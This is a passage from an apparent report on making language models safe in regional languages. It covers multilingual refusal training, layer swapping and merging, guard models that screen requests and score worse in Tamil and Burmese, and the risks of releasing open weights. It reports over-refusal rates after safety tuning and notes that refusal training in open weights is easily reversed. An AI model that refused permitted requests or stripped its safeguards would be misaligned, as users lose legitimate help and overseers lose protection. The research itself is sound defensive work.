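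The team used 2,500 English requests to produce training and test data in 44 languages, including about 187,000 harmless prompts that a model can safely answer in full and 97,000 with local references. Speakers of 11 of the languages then checked a small sample. They rated the requests 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. When they disagreed with a "harmless" label, it was often because the request still seemed harmful to them. Most languages in this check had only one or two raters.

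To test the data, the team fine-tuned several models on refusals, harmless answers and general instructions, then applied preference optimisation to answers the tuned models generated. The table shows results for four chat models before training, after fine-tuning and after preference optimisation. The first two measures use requests in up to 60 languages, which the team built from HarmBench and kept out of the training data. GSM8K is an English test of school maths. All figures are percentages.

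| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

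All four models ended up complying with few harmful requests, and the gains were nearly as large in languages that the training data didn't cover. Preference optimisation removed much of the over-refusal that fine-tuning had caused, except in Olmo, which still refused about a fifth of the harmless requests, compared with 2.7% at the start. The true figure may be lower, since the human raters disputed a third of the "harmless" labels.

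The training also made the models much less capable. All four lost 7 to 16 points in maths, and three also lost 5 to 8 points on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. The team suggests that the general instruction data it mixed in may have been of poor quality. If so, a developer with better data could avoid part of the loss, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The test requests also came from the same template process as the training data, although from different English originals. On Aya's independent red-teaming set, all four models started at 2.1% or less, which left little room for improvement, and finished at 0.5% or less. Scores for toxic continuations improved for two models and worsened for the other two. The large gains thus come from one style of request, and developers should confirm them with prompts from another source.

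### Layer swapping

Some developers have plenty of instruction data in their language but no safety data. The simplest remedy is to mix English safety examples into the language training. Shin and Hwang compared this with a more elaborate method, layer swapping. A language model is a stack of layers, each processing the output of the one below. Layer swapping builds a new model from some layers of a copy trained for the language and other layers of a copy trained for safety.

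Shin and Hwang start from a chat model and fine-tune two copies. The language expert is one of the Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu models described earlier, and the safety expert learns from 2,000 English safety examples. For a given layer, let B be the list of parameters in the original model, L the list in the language expert and S the list in the safety expert. The relative changes are

c(L) = ‖L − B‖ / ‖B‖ and c(S) = ‖S − B‖ / ‖B‖

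where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list, the square root of the sum of its squares. The safety expert may have changed more than the language expert overall, so each change is divided by the total for that expert across all layers. This gives the share of the expert's total change that occurred in this layer, p(L) or p(S). The choice then depends on the difference

d = p(S) − p(L)

If d is above 0.001, the new model gets the safety expert's layer. If d is below −0.001, it gets the language expert's. In between, it gets the average of the two. For example, if a layer accounts for 3.4% of the safety expert's total change and 3.0% of the language expert's, d is 0.004, so the new model gets the safety expert's layer. A finer version makes this choice separately for each layer's attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and its feed-forward part, which processes each token by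 itself.

The method assumes that the layers that changed most in safety training matter most for safety. In the Korean version of Llama, the language expert had changed most in the lowest and highest layers and the safety expert in the middle ones, which would make swapping layers easy. The pattern was less clear in Bengali and Swahili.

Only the combining step is training-free, although Shin and Hwang use the term for the whole method. A developer has to fine-tune both experts first, and the team did this on four Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada graphics processors. Training the safety expert requires no data in the target language, and developers can reuse the same safety expert with every language expert built from the same chat model.

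The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses on MultiJail for the layer-by-layer version. "Mixed" is one fine-tuning run on the language and safety data together. Qwen3Guard judged the responses. In a check of 50 answers per language, it agreed with human reviewers 100% of the time in Korean, 86% in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili, and it did better than the Gemma judge in each language.

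| Model | Language | Original | Language expert | Mixed | Safety expert | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Korean | 36.1 | 54.8 | 35.9 | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bengali | 36.6 | 36.9 | 22.2 | 16.6 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Swahili | 14.7 | 17.8 | 12.7 | 10.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Telugu | 42.8 | 41.8 | 33.3 | 24.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | Korean | 11.0 | 40.1 | 12.1 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
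| Qwen3 8B | Bengali | 17.0 | 20.1 | 23.2 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | Swahili | 27.2 | 27.9 | 29.2 | 31.4 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | Telugu | 33.5 | 41.2 | 38.7 | 34.3 | 33.7 |

Language training had done the most damage in Korean, and swapping undid it there. On average, swapping lowered the rate from 37.8% to 18.7% for the Llama language experts and from 32.3% to 21.5% for the Qwen ones. Mixed training lowered it only to 26.0% and 25.8%, though it did slightly better than swapping for Llama in Bengali and Swahili.

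Qwen did not become safer in Swahili. The safety expert gave more unsafe answers there than the original model, so there was no improvement to transfer. Qwen's Swahili is weak (it solved 43% of maths problems in Swahili and 82% in Korean), and English safety training may carry over poorly to a language that a model handles badly. The judge is right 70% of the time, so differences of a few points in Swahili are also very uncertain.

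The table also shows that the English safety expert alone was about as safe as the swapped model, with averages of 16.0% for Llama and 21.6% for Qwen. Swapping is therefore only worth the effort if it keeps language ability that the safety expert lacks, and the evidence that it does is thin. On tests of general knowledge, reading and maths in the target languages, the swapped Llama models scored 1.4 to 2.0 points higher on average than the safety expert. But the language training had added little ability to preserve, since the original Llama scored higher than the language experts on both knowledge and maths. Testing whether swapping keeps a large gain in language ability would require a model like SahabatAI or SEA-LION, whose developers trained it on far more text. MultiJail contains no harmless requests, so these results don't show whether the safer models also refuse such requests needlessly.

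Other methods change smaller parts of a model. Lemofouet and colleagues describe Sparse Weight Editing, which calculates a correction for a small subset of parameters without further training, and Soteria, which adjusts the attention components most responsible for harmful answers in a given language. According to their review, both reduced harmful answers with little loss of ability.

### What model merging preserves

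Model merging, as in BYOL, combines entire models instead of choosing among their layers. Zamir and colleagues cite earlier work to support their claim that this preserves the chat model's safety behaviour. Their headline results cover ability but don't include an unsafe-response rate. They report an average improvement of about 12% over strong multilingual models on 12 tests in Chichewa and Māori, with ability in English and other languages preserved.

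The claim also covers only what the chat model already does. If the original chat model fulfilled most harmful requests in Chichewa, a perfect merge would fulfil them too, possibly in better Chichewa.

Shin and Hwang also tested a similar method, task arithmetic, which adds up the changes from the safety and language experts across the whole model. By Qwen3Guard's ratings, it reduced the average unsafe-response rate from 37.8% to 23.0% for Llama and from 32.3% to 25.7% for Qwen. This left Llama safer than its original chat model (32.6%) but Qwen less safe than its original (22.2%). The experiment didn't directly test BYOL, whose language experts are built from a base model and have also gone through continued pretraining.

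A developer who merges models needs only arithmetic to change the proportions. But a larger share of the safety expert doesn't guarantee a safer model. When Shin and Hwang raised its weight in the blended parts of their Bengali models from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7, the unsafe-response rate fell steadily for Llama (24.8%, 22.3%, 21.0%), but for Qwen it fell and then rose (16.8%, 14.6%, 19.1%). The developer therefore has to test the safety of each mixture in the target language.

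### One objective for several languages

A developer can also train a model to treat a request the same way in every language, instead of combining models after training. Lemofouet and colleagues describe one such method, the multilingual consistency loss of Bu and colleagues (2026). It needs translations of the requests but no example answers in the target languages.

The method works on a model's internal representation of a request, the long list of numbers that Oppong and colleagues also examined. If a model represents a harmful request in Tamil much as it represents the same request in English, the later layers should respond to both in the same way. Training therefore pulls the representations of the translations into the same direction. Lemofouet and colleagues describe the loss in words. A simple formula that expresses the same idea is

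Loss = A + λ · (1/K) · Σ [ 1 − cos(h₀, hₖ) ]

Here A is an ordinary safety-tuning loss in English, such as the one for direct preference optimisation. K is the number of other languages, h₀ is the representation of a request in English, hₖ is its representation in language k, and the sum runs over the K languages. The cosine measures whether two lists point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

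The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so the second term is zero when all the translations point the same way as the English request. λ sets how much this agreement counts compared with safety in English. Each training step lowers both terms, so the model learns to refuse in English and to treat the other languages like English at the same time.

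Agreement alone would not make a model safe. A model could satisfy the second term perfectly by representing every request in the same direction, but it would then be unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in any language. The first term prevents this if its data includes harmless requests that the model should answer. The method also can't supply local knowledge. If a model answers a question about Pancasila badly in English, making its Indonesian answer agree reproduces the mistake.

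Another method, MPO (multilingual reward gap optimisation), optimises the reward gap across languages. The reward gap is the margin by which a model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one. Lemofouet and colleagues report that MPO consistently outperformed direct preference optimisation on multilingual safety tests, and that the consistency loss improved transfer between languages. They give no rates for either, so developers can't compare the size of these effects with those of IndoSafety-Train or layer swapping.

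### How guard models screen text

In input screening, a guard model estimates the probability that the user's request is harmful. If the estimate is above the deployer's threshold, the service returns a fixed refusal without running the chat model. In output screening, the guard checks the chat model's answer, usually together with the request.

Input screening can block a request before the model spends computing time on an answer, but it misses requests that look innocent and still lead to a harmful reply. Output screening can catch those replies, but the user has to wait until the guard has checked the text. A service can use both. The guard needs its own memory and computing time, which matters for a school or clinic that runs everything on one machine.

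A low threshold stops more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of those that the guard catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks by mistake. Of all the requests it blocks, the share that are really harmful is

hs / (hs + (1 − h)f)

Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful, and that the guard blocks 90% of those and 5% of harmless ones. Then only about 15% of blocked requests are harmful (0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495)). If the guard makes more mistakes in Burmese than in English, Burmese speakers will get more needless refusals, less protection, or both.

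### Where guards fail in Southeast Asia

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested 20 guards, some of them general chat models that they had instructed to act as guards. The test covers English and seven languages of the region: Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. It has three parts:

- General requests come from existing English safety tests. The team translated them by machine, and people who spoke the language edited the result.
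- Everyday cultural requests are about 1,338 local topics. Native speakers wrote safe and unsafe prompts on these topics.
- Content requests ask a model to encourage, explain or misrepresent something that people in the country consider wrong. Four people labelled each one.

The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and the area summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. A perfect guard scores 100, and one that flags items at random scores roughly the percentage of harmful items in the test.

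On average, the guards scored 5 to 6 points lower in the regional languages than in English on each part of the test. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest. The table gives the scores for requests, with the English score first in each pair and the regional-language average second.

| Guard | General | Everyday cultural | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4 27B, as a guard | 90.9 / 88.5 | 98.2 / 97.4 | 65.4 / 64.7 |
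| Gemma 3 27B, as a guard | 89.3 / 87.5 | 98.0 / 97.0 | 65.8 / 65.3 |
| GPT-4o, as a guard | 94.9 / 92.3 | 98.9 / 98.1 | 65.2 / 59.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 / 90.4 | 97.3 / 95.7 | 56.7 / 47.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 92.6 / 84.6 | 94.6 / 84.7 | 46.0 / 32.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 90.1 / 81.6 | 91.8 / 86.4 | 45.7 / 33.9 |

A newer guard isn't necessarily better in these languages. Llama Guard 4 lost 8 to 14 points outside English, while the smaller Llama Guard 3 8B lost 2 to 9. Gaikwad used the weakest of the three, Llama Guard 3 1B, to judge answers in Yoruba, Tagalog and other languages, which is a further reason to treat the resulting rates with caution.

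All the guards did much worse on content requests, even in English, so translation can't be the main cause. Part of the drop comes from the measure, because fewer of these requests count as harmful, which lowers the score a guard would get by guessing. Another part comes from the labellers, who often disagreed about cultural matters. For example, criticism of the Thai royal family is legal as long as it isn't an insult, but some Thais find it unacceptable. The team marked such cases as "sensitive" and counted sensitive requests as safe but sensitive answers as harmful, because a model can still respond to a delicate question with care. A guard that blocks every question about the monarchy therefore loses points, although a cautious deployer in Thailand might want that. Deployers have to decide for themselves what their service should allow.

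### Guards for the region

AI Singapore, where several of the test's creators work, built SEA-LION v4 27B on Gemma 3 27B. As guards, the two models scored within 2 points of each other on every measure in the table, so the regional training made little difference to this task. Both did better than GPT-4o on content requests in regional languages (about 65 against 60). But putting a 27-billion-parameter guard in front of a 9-billion-parameter chat model would quadruple the parameters a deployer has to run.

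Purpose-built guards can be smaller. *SEA-Guard* (2026) presents a family of guards for Southeast Asia. Its developers used a system of AI agents to generate safety examples specific to the region, because native speakers who can write and label such data are scarce. They report that SEA-Guard consistently beats existing guards at detecting regionally sensitive or harmful content and still performs well on general safety.

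Lemofouet and colleagues describe SEALGuard, a separate project whose developers used LoRA to fine-tune it on 266,000 local and translated prompts in nine languages. Its developers report a 48% higher success rate than Llama Guard at stopping harmful prompts. LionGuard 2, a small classifier for Singapore, includes local categories of harm and examples in Singlish. Its developers found that adding plain translations to its training data made it worse.

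Where no local guard exists, a deployer can translate each message into English and screen the translation. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which this worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. This doesn't contradict the LionGuard result, which concerns the data used to train a guard rather than the messages it screens. The method requires a good translation program.

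### Why public weights limit every method

These methods work only while the deployer keeps them in place. A deployer may leave out a guard to save memory, because it blocks too many harmless questions, or because they want harmful answers. Unlike the developer of a hosted service, the publisher of a downloadable model can recommend a guard but cannot require one.

Refusals trained into a model's weights are harder to leave out of a release by accident. LoRA can save its changes in a separate file, so a developer should merge them into the main weights before publishing. But anyone can train the published model further, and even training on harmless data can weaken refusals.

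Publishing the safety data may help well-meaning deployers as much as publishing the tuned model, though someone who wants a model without refusals will leave the safety examples out. A hospital that fine-tunes a chat model on its own documents could mix in safety examples in its patients' language and then retest the model. The ETH Zurich team has released its data for 44 languages, and the Amália consortium has released its data for Portuguese. Shin and Hwang's results suggest that mixing helps but may not be enough. For Qwen in Korean, it lowered the unsafe-response rate from 40.1% to 12.1%, close to the original 11.0%, while in Bengali the mixed model was less safe than the language expert.

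## Open, restricted and withdrawn releases

A developer can publish all, some or none of what went into a finished chat model. A full release includes the weights, the training data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved at earlier stages of training). A developer that publishes none of these offers only hosted access or keeps the model private. Developers cannot take back a download, so any restriction has to take effect before the download or be enforced through the law afterwards.

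### What each form of release can enforce

Sarvam AI, Gnani.AI and the Amália consortium chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which puts no limits on what people use a model for. Anyone may change the model and sell the result if they pass on the licence and existing notices and mark the files they changed. A company could therefore remove a model's refusals and sell the new version without breaching the licence.

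Some developers restrict how their models may be used. A Responsible AI License (RAIL), for example, allows free use except for a list of forbidden purposes. This gives the developer a legal claim against someone who breaks the terms, but no technical means of stopping them. The developer has to learn of the misuse and identify the person, then persuade a court that the licence is binding. Lawyers haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights. Someone who runs a model at home to write scam messages is unlikely to be caught this way. The restrictions probably have more influence on companies, whose lawyers read the terms before the company builds a product.

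With access on request, the developer approves each recipient. It can turn away suspicious applicants, and if a copy leaks, it knows who had one. But the restriction lasts only as long as every recipient keeps the files private. If n people receive the model and each passes it on with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one copy gets out is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of 100 recipients independently has a 1% probability of leaking the model, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A developer can lower the risk by approving fewer people, but then fewer people test the model.

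In a staged release, the developer opens access in steps and can cancel the next step if testers find a serious problem. It can also withdraw the model completely, but only if testers have used a hosted version and have not received the weights. The Amália consortium gave researchers hosted access for months before it published the weights, and it could have withdrawn the model completely at any point in that period.

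Developers can also publish the finished chat model and withhold the base model or intermediate checkpoints. This restriction doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation after download, because outsiders never receive the withheld files. Its safety benefit depends on what else outsiders can get.

### Evon v3.3

Gnani launched Evon v3.3 in New Delhi on 28 August 2026, weeks before its technical report appeared. The Indian Express (2026) reported that developers could download the weights free "upon request" from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. Gnani's page there, *gnani-evon-v3.3-30B-A3B*, gives ordinary download commands and doesn't mention a request or approval. It showed 585 downloads in a month. AIKosh, the Indian government's model portal, also lists the model as "Open" (*gnani-evon-v3-30B-A3B*, 2026).

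This doesn't rule out a request form, since Hugging Face lets publishers require one before a download. But a form would restrict little, because Apache 2.0 lets anyone who gets the weights republish them without asking. Gnani's form would record only the people who requested the model through its own page. FriendliAI, which runs models for paying customers, listed Evon within days of the launch (*gnani-evon-v3.3*, 2026). The listing doesn't prove that FriendliAI stored a copy, but the licence allows it to.

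Raj and colleagues write that Gnani also plans to publish a compressed version, which would take up 32 gigabytes instead of 63.5. Gnani doesn't plan to release Evon-Base (the model before instruction tuning) or any intermediate checkpoint, and the release plan doesn't include a reason for withholding them.

Withholding a base model can be a safety measure, because a base model has no reliable refusals that a misuser would need to remove. It gives little protection here, because Gnani adapted Evon from a base model that Nvidia had already published, and anyone can train the released version further. Outsiders can't get the model as it was after about 35,000 processor-hours of continued pretraining, most of it aimed at Indian languages, but before Gnani's later tuning. A competitor could build its own chat model from that version, so Gnani's motive for withholding it may well be commercial.

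The lack of a checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning hinders researchers more than misusers. Gnani claims on its model page that this stage sharpened Evon's "refusal behavior", although none of the rewards it reported concerned refusals. Outsiders can't test the claim without that checkpoint.

Gnani has also withheld an experimental version trained with a reward for answering in the user's language. This version scored 14.6 points higher than the starting checkpoint on a combined measure of Indian-language ability, while the released model scored 5.2 points higher. Its English ability fell by 5.4 points, compared with 1.7 for the released model, but a developer building a service for Tamil speakers might accept that.

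### GPT-SW3

AI Sweden, the country's national centre for applied AI, tried a more cautious approach in 2023. It had built a family of models for the Nordic languages with the research institute RISE and the research programme WASP. The paper *GPT-SW3* (2023) reports model sizes from 126 million to 40 billion parameters and a training set of about 320 billion tokens of Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic, English and code.

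Before the first release, in January, Gillblad (2023) wrote in *GPT-SW3 Pre-release* that AI Sweden feared people could use the models to produce hateful or misleading text, and that the models might contain sensitive information from their training data. He also argued that only research and real use would show how to reduce these risks. AI Sweden therefore limited access to people who promised to avoid harmful uses and to share what they learned. According to AI Sweden's *Pre-release GPT-SW3*, applicants also had to accept a licence and pass a manual review.

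On 16 November, AI Sweden opened the models, including the base versions, to everyone. Sahlgren (2023), in *Open release of GPT-SW3*, wrote that researchers in the Nordic region had used the models while access was restricted and that, given their feedback, an open release was "the natural next step". He didn't report what they had found about hateful text or sensitive data. Two comments on AI Sweden's conference slides are positive, and one praises models that government bodies can run on their own computers. Sahlgren's list of instruction data includes general collections and material from a Swedish guide to medicines, but no safety dataset. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the ten months of restricted access uncovered any serious problems.

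Restrictions on use remained after the approval process ended. Anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to the terms of its licence (AI Sweden, 2023). AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3 Model Guidelines and Use Policies* prohibits terrorism, human trafficking, discrimination and harassment, among other things. It also prohibits any use that isn't in line with "Lawful AI", as European ethics guidelines define it "from time to time". A company that downloaded the model in 2023 would therefore have to follow later changes to those guidelines to know what it may do. To enforce the policy, AI Sweden would have to find out how the company was using the model.

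WASP, the project's partner, calls the licence "open and permissive" in *Open release of GPT-SW3*. The European Open Source AI Index classes it as a modified RAIL that hasn't been approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. Both descriptions fit, because access is free to anyone but the licence bans certain uses.

AI Sweden hasn't withdrawn the models. In July 2026 it still offered one of the chat versions, *gpt-sw3-1.3b-instruct*, with a warning about limitations in bias and safety.

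### CKIP-Llama-2-7b

Academia Sinica, Taiwan's leading research institute, put a chat model online on 6 October 2023 and removed it three days later. The model, CKIP-Llama-2-7b, was Meta's Llama 2 adapted to traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. Users soon found that it described itself as Chinese and named Xi Jinping as the national leader, according to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023). The model also gave National Day as 1 October, China's date, instead of 10 October, Taiwan's. A lawmaker from the governing party called this a matter of information security and "cognitive warfare".

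*Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023) reports Academia Sinica's response that the model wasn't an official product but the partial result of individual researchers' work. The model was meant to improve Llama 2's traditional Chinese, and it could write analyses of people and events in the Ming and Qing dynasties. The researcher in charge said that it wasn't designed to answer questions about the anthem or the constitution. Academia Sinica's president, James Liao, told reporters that a researcher had wanted to save time by letting the public test a program that wasn't fully tested, and he promised an audit procedure. It thus seems that one researcher decided to publish the model and the institute had to answer for that decision.

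Liao attributed the answers to training data that the researcher had converted from simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, to traditional characters. Conversion leaves the content unchanged, so a sentence about "our" National Day keeps the mainland date. The model also told users that laboratories in Shanghai had developed it, which looks like another chatbot's description of itself, copied with the rest of the data. Lee Yuh-jye, a research fellow at Academia Sinica, gave a somewhat different explanation in the Liberty Times, blaming Chinese web content that had reached the model through Llama 2.

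Ordinary safety tuning would not have prevented this, because the questions were harmless and a model should answer them. Any local resident could have exposed the problem before release by asking the model a few basic questions about Taiwan.

The institute appears to have withdrawn both the hosted chat and the weights. The evidence that it withdrew the weights is one report in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. In *环球时报记者亲测发现:台“自研”人工智能显示台湾属于中国*, Xu writes that the test page and all the download links came down on the afternoon of 9 October. The newspaper had an obvious interest in the model's answers, but little reason to invent this detail. It is unknown whether anyone kept a copy, though three days was long enough to download a model of this size many times.

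Copies of such models spread, as copies of Amália did. For example, the code-hosting site GitCode carries a copy of another Taiwanese chat model, MiuLab's *Taiwan LLM 7B v2.1 chat*.

### Lucie

In France, the software company Linagora withdrew only the hosted service for Lucie, a state-funded model intended for education. The company opened a public chat with Lucie on 23 January 2025. The trial was supposed to last a month, but Linagora closed it by 25 January after users mocked Lucie's answers on social media, including one about the square root of a goat (Le Bonbon, *"Lucie," the French AI supported by the government, shut down*, 2025).

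*Les concepteurs de Lucie, une IA française destinée à l'éducation* quotes the statement in which Linagora explained the decision. The company called Lucie an academic research project and said the launch was premature. It had known the instruction tuning was incomplete but wrongly thought it could open the chat anyway. As in Taiwan, the developers let the public try a model they knew wasn't ready. A closed trial like AI Sweden's could have found the same mistakes in private.

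*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie training dataset*, a conference abstract by Linagora's Lorré, reports that the weights of both the base model and the instruction-tuned version are public under Apache 2.0. Closing the chat protected pupils and other casual users from wrong answers and spared the company further ridicule, but it did not affect downloaded copies. Those copies matter little when the fault is false statements about goats, but they would matter more if the model gave working instructions for a crime.

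Linagora and its partners also published the training data, about 2.3 trillion tokens, 40% of it from French sources. This let others see what the developers had filtered out. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes how they excluded web addresses blacklisted for toxic content, removed pages with toxic words, and replaced email addresses with random ones. They also dropped every site that, as of July 2024, refused access to the crawler of the web archive Common Crawl.

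Published data is no easier to recall than published weights. If a newspaper refused access in August 2024, or someone found their home address in the text, the developers could leave that text out of the next edition, but they couldn't remove it from other people's copies or from models already trained on it. The sources also have their own terms, so a company that reuses the data has to check more than one licence. For example, a small collection of chats from an online board game is under a licence that bars commercial use.

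### Which failures become public

Newspapers covered CKIP-Llama-2-7b and Lucie because their mistakes were easy to understand and, in one case, politically charged. Users also had a reason to post those mistakes, whereas someone who gets usable advice on fraud from a model in Sundanese has good reason to keep quiet. The reported cases are therefore a poor guide to how often regional-language models cause harm, or what kind. Neither withdrawal followed a report that someone had used the model to hurt anyone.

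A lack of reports about the other models is weak evidence too. Gnani can't see what people do with Evon on their own machines, and Apache 2.0 doesn't require them to report anything. AI Sweden asked its first users to share what they learned, but someone who had used GPT-SW3 to write hateful text is unlikely to have reported it. Developers could learn more by testing the published weights, or paying others to test them, than by waiting for complaints.

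## What harm open weights add in a regional language

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm that the release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow. A chat model that answers harmful requests may add little marginal risk if, for example, a fraudster could get the same text from another model or write it in five minutes. For a regional-language model, marginal risk depends on the threat and on how well other tools handle the language.

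### Marginal risk step by step

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. An assessor takes one threat at a time and works through these steps:

1. The threat: who would misuse the model, for what purpose, and with what money and skill.
2. Existing tools: what that person can already do with web search, closed models, older open models or hired help.
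3. The addition: what the new model would let the same person do that was impossible or more expensive before.
4. Defences: which existing protections, such as spam filters, would still stop the harm, and how easily people could build new ones.

The original list has six steps because it separates existing defences from new ones and ends with a statement of assumptions.

A simple formula expresses the comparison between the second and third steps. Let V(m) be the harm that a given person could do with tool m. A new model adds

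max(0, V(new) − V(best existing))

The result is zero if the person already has something as good, however harmful the new model's answers are.

The harm that open weights add can differ greatly between threats. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the automated search for software flaws, because attackers and defenders had long used other tools for it. But they judged that open image models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people. Non-experts could make such images of a particular person on an ordinary laptop, and there was no good defence against models already in circulation. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Those six may still be right about the danger, but on their own they don't show that open weights add to it.

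The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency, used the same comparison in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), written for the president. The report's *Background* chapter calls a risk marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater with large general models than with other technology, and greater with future releases than with weights already public.

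NTIA counts models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as part of the existing technology. By that rule, Amália, SeaLLMs 3 and Agaram would add no marginal risk. A size limit suits threats that require the most capable models, but not fraud, since a model with 9 billion parameters can write fluent Portuguese.

NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in future. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence, including on how long open models take to catch up with closed ones.

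Evidence on the added harm is still limited in 2026. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, but notes that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools. Such comparison is thus more widely accepted as a method than it is practiced.

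### Weapons and cyberattacks

Someone who wants help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a company's network will look for the most capable model available. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

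The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. One simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, the gap was up to seven months. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A long run on a simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched.

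Later tests put the gap towards the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the best open model in October 2026, 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. The tests differ from AISI's, so these figures don't prove that the gap has grown. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test, but still fell well short of the leading American models.

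Even so, open models can now do real damage. Epoch also reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Kapoor and colleagues' reassuring conclusion about software flaws therefore no longer holds for the strongest open models.

The gap between open and closed models in biology was small in August 2025, when OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a test OpenAI ran before the release, in which the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

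Releasing a small regional model adds almost nothing to the risk that open models will help attackers with virology or hacking. Most of the models in the earlier sections have 7 to 9 billion parameters and were built from a parent model that anyone could already download. Their developers trained them further on Javanese or Portuguese, not on those subjects. An attacker who can run open models has far better ones to choose from. Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders time to prepare, and releasing an adapted 8-billion-parameter model doesn't shorten that lag.

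Weak refusals hardly change this conclusion. AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, and safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. A determined attacker therefore gains little from a regional model that refuses less than its parent. Refusals matter more for casual users, who don't modify the model.

There are two possible exceptions. The first is when someone reads only a poorly served language and might understand a dangerous answer from a regional model but not one from GLM-5.2. But that person could translate the stronger model's answer, and a regional model's better Sundanese doesn't help if the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. The second is a large model trained from scratch, such as Sarvam 105B. It has no public parent to compare it with, so its developer should test it directly against the strongest open models.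 AISI's comparison didn't include any regional models, so the low estimate for small ones is based only on their size and origin.

### Fraud, harassment and influence operations

Fraud and many influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion through deception, depend less on expert knowledge than on convincing writing. For these threats, fluency in the regional language may itself be the new capability that open weights provide.

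How much harm a regional model adds depends on the language. General models already write good Hindi and Thai, so a regional model may improve a scam message only slightly. The gain could be larger for a regional variety such as European Portuguese. A message supposedly from a bank in Lisbon would look suspicious with Brazilian wording, and in the Amália team's test, Gemma usually used Brazilian wording while Amália usually did not. In some African languages, general open models can barely write coherent text, but regional models aren't always fluent either, as AfriqueQwen's Bible verses in Twi showed.

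An assessor then has to ask what the fraudster could use instead. A gang of native speakers can already write good Javanese, so a model saves them only labour. A foreign group with no Javanese speakers gains much more, although it could also hire someone, use a translation program or try a hosted model. GPT-4o could already answer in Javanese and Sundanese when Azmi and colleagues tested it. OpenAI can watch for misuse and close accounts, but nobody supervises a downloaded model.

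Cheaper writing can make new kinds of fraud pay. Let c be the cost of one attempt, r the share of attempts that succeed and v the average amount stolen. Fraud is profitable when

r · v > c

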